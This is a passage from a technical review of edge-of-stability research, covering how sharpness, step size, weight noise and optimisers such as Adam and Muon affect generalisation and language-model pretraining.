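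The bound rests on the demanding assumptions that the loss is bounded, the updates are smooth, and stretching rates are similar across the attractor. ReLU networks do not meet the smoothness condition. The dimension can also be very large, because directions with almost no curvature barely shrink. A single direction with a rate of 0.2 offsets 2,000 directions with rates of −0.0001, and all of them count towards $D$. With 60,000 examples, a loss between 0 and 1 and $\delta=0.01$, the middle term alone exceeds 1 once $D$ is above about 810, so the bound guarantees nothing. Evidence that the measure is useful in practice therefore has to come from experiments.

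Those experiments are correlational. The smallest network had 12,960 weights, few enough to compute its full Hessian spectrum. Across 25 combinations of step size and batch size on MNIST, the sharpness dimension tracked the generalisation gap better than the largest stretching rate and several measures computed from the training path did. In a network with 278,800 weights, an estimate of the dimension again had the highest rank correlation with the gap over the whole grid. But when only the step size or only the batch size varied, the competing measures did about as well. Since the step size enters the formula for $D$ directly, part of the overall correlation may come from the settings themselves.

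The dimension also tracked the drop in the gap during grokking on addition modulo 97, about as well as the Hessian trace or better. For GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on a small text dataset, estimates of the dimension had the most consistent positive correlation with the gap across three optimisers. In practice, the calculation uses Hessians at one set of weights near the end of training, so it samples the attractor at a single point.

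### Which examples gain and lose

The stability limit affects some examples differently from others, which a single test accuracy can hide. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* by splitting a training run in two. They trained a fully connected network to distinguish cars from trucks in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, using full-batch gradient descent and squared error. When the sharpness reached the limit of 200, one copy continued with a step size of 0.01 and stayed at the limit. The other halved its step size, which raised its limit to 400. Because the copies shared all their earlier training and the comparison adjusts for the shorter steps, the later differences are effects of the change in step size.

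They followed four groups of 50 training examples:

- typical images near the average of their class;
- images close to the boundary between the classes;
- images pushed far away from the other class, with correct labels;
- typical images with the wrong label.

The copy that stayed at the edge reduced the loss faster on far-out and mislabelled images, while typical and boundary images did better in the copy that left the edge. These results are medians over five seeds. A similar trade-off appeared with other architectures, optimisers and pairs of classes, but it weakened as the number of classes grew.

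Kwag and colleagues trace the effect to the self-stabilising oscillation along the top eigenvector. A group benefits if its gradient points along that eigenvector and stays large. They tested each condition separately. When they moved the far-out images the same distance but in random directions, the group's gradient no longer lined up with the eigenvector and its advantage largely disappeared. When they replaced squared error with cross-entropy, the gradients of confidently classified images shrank, and only the mislabelled group still benefited.

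Faster learning at the edge therefore does not always help generalisation, since the network may fit wrong labels sooner. For cats and dogs, boundary images dominated the top eigenvector, and the network at the edge held up better against small adversarial changes to boundary images in the test set. After Kwag and colleagues pushed the far-out training images further away, those images dominated instead and the advantage reversed. Both results are preliminary, since they come from one seed and 50 test images, with each image accounting for two percentage points. Still, they suggest that findings on sharpness may conflict because the same limit on curvature can favour different examples in different datasets.

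### Lowering the limit with weight noise

Variational learning can also lower the stability limit without changing the step size. It trains a probability distribution over weights instead of a single set of weights. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (Ghosh, Cong and colleagues, 2025) analyses the simplest version, in which each update averages the gradients at $K$ randomly perturbed copies of the current weights.

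On a quadratic loss, the perturbations add noise to the gradient, and the noise is strongest in steep directions. If each weight's perturbation has variance $\sigma^2$ and $g$ is the unperturbed gradient along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the loss in that direction falls on average when

$$\lambda+\frac{\sigma^2\lambda^3}{Kg^2}<\frac2\eta$$

With $\eta=0.1$ and $Kg^2/\sigma^2=300$, the largest stable curvature is 12.9, compared with 20 for gradient descent. Halving the number of perturbed copies lowers it to 11.0. This limit also changes during training because it depends on the current gradient.

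The sharpness of real networks followed this moving limit closely. On CIFAR-10, Ghosh and colleagues found that training with noise gave lower sharpness and higher test accuracy than gradient descent for a fully connected network, a ResNet-20 and a vision transformer. Increasing the noise variance or using fewer copies lowered the sharpness further, until training diverged.

This method changes the noise, which moves the stability limit and also penalises curvature. Averaging the loss over perturbed weights adds approximately $\tfrac12\sigma^2\operatorname{tr}H$ to the loss, so the penalty applies even when training is well within the limit. Comparing the method with gradient descent at a larger step size, chosen to give the same sharpness, would help to separate the two effects.

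### Language models and adaptive optimisers

Hessian eigenvalues require a lot of computation for large language models. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, instead find the smallest step size that would raise the loss along the current update direction. The critical sharpness is 2 divided by this step size, and computing it takes only five or six evaluations of the loss. For gradient descent on a quadratic loss, the critical sharpness is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by how much of the squared gradient lies along each eigenvector.

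Weighting curvature by the gradient along each direction matters for Adam. *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) constructs a case in which the preconditioned sharpness stays far above its threshold because the gradient has almost no component along the sharpest direction. The curvature along directions that do contribute to the gradient approaches the threshold instead.

Kalra and colleagues trained GPT-style models with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. The preconditioned sharpness fell as the step size warmed up, stayed at the threshold while the step size was constant, and rose as the step size decayed. Critical sharpness followed the same pattern at slightly lower values. In public checkpoints of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, critical sharpness kept rising through training.

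*Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs, with models of 43 to 787 million parameters. The loss of a language model has negative curvature in some directions, which the theory of minima leaves out. After warm-up, this negative curvature was at most a tenth as strong as the largest positive curvature, but it was enough to make a quadratic model of the loss diverge at any step size. Cai and colleagues canceled the negative curvature with a small penalty on displacement. They then simulated training on the quadratic model at a range of step sizes and recorded the smallest one at which the weights diverged.

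At many checkpoints, this critical step size was close to the one in use, so the model was at the edge of stability. There were clear exceptions:

- After a sufficiently large cut in the step size, training left the edge and did not return during the run.
- With small batches, the simulations stayed bounded at every step size tested once the early phase was over.
- With a very large peak step size of 0.04, the critical step size averaged only about a tenth of the actual one. The final evaluation loss was also higher than with smaller peaks.

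Across five text datasets, the edge appeared at larger batch sizes on those where training could use larger batches with little loss in quality. This correlation is based on five points and does not establish that the edge is useful.

A more direct test comes from Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*. Muon is an optimiser that replaces the gradient of each weight matrix with a matrix whose non-zero singular values are all about 1. Chen and colleagues resumed training from a checkpoint of a 22-million-parameter model and one of a 130-million-parameter model, with the step size halved, unchanged or doubled. Doubling the step size initially made the average update raise the loss. Within 1,000 updates, the curvature along the update in the 130-million-parameter model returned almost exactly to the balance point, where an average update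 leaves the loss unchanged. After the scheduled decay, the doubled step size gave the lower validation loss in both models.

A temporary rise in loss is therefore not a reason to reject a larger step size. But the original step size may have been too small for the remaining schedule, and the instability may have been a side effect of increasing it. Chen and colleagues leave repeating the experiment across training seeds to future work.

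These experiments do not measure a generalisation gap in the sense used for image classifiers. Chen and colleagues train on fresh text in every batch, so the training loss before each update already estimates the loss on new text. A lower validation loss therefore mainly means that the model has learned more from the same number of updates, and larger steps can help without reducing overfitting.

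*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) changed the pre-training recipe and then measured how much a model forgot during fine-tuning, which continues training on a narrower dataset. Larger step sizes, a shorter final decay of the step size and sharpness-aware minimisation each improved the trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting. The resulting models also lost less performance when their weights were rounded or had random noise added.

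Leaving the original low-loss region can sometimes help, however. Kalra and colleagues measured the curvature of the pre-training loss along fine-tuning updates, which gives the largest step that does not raise that loss. Steps above this limit improved scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, were better with steps below it.
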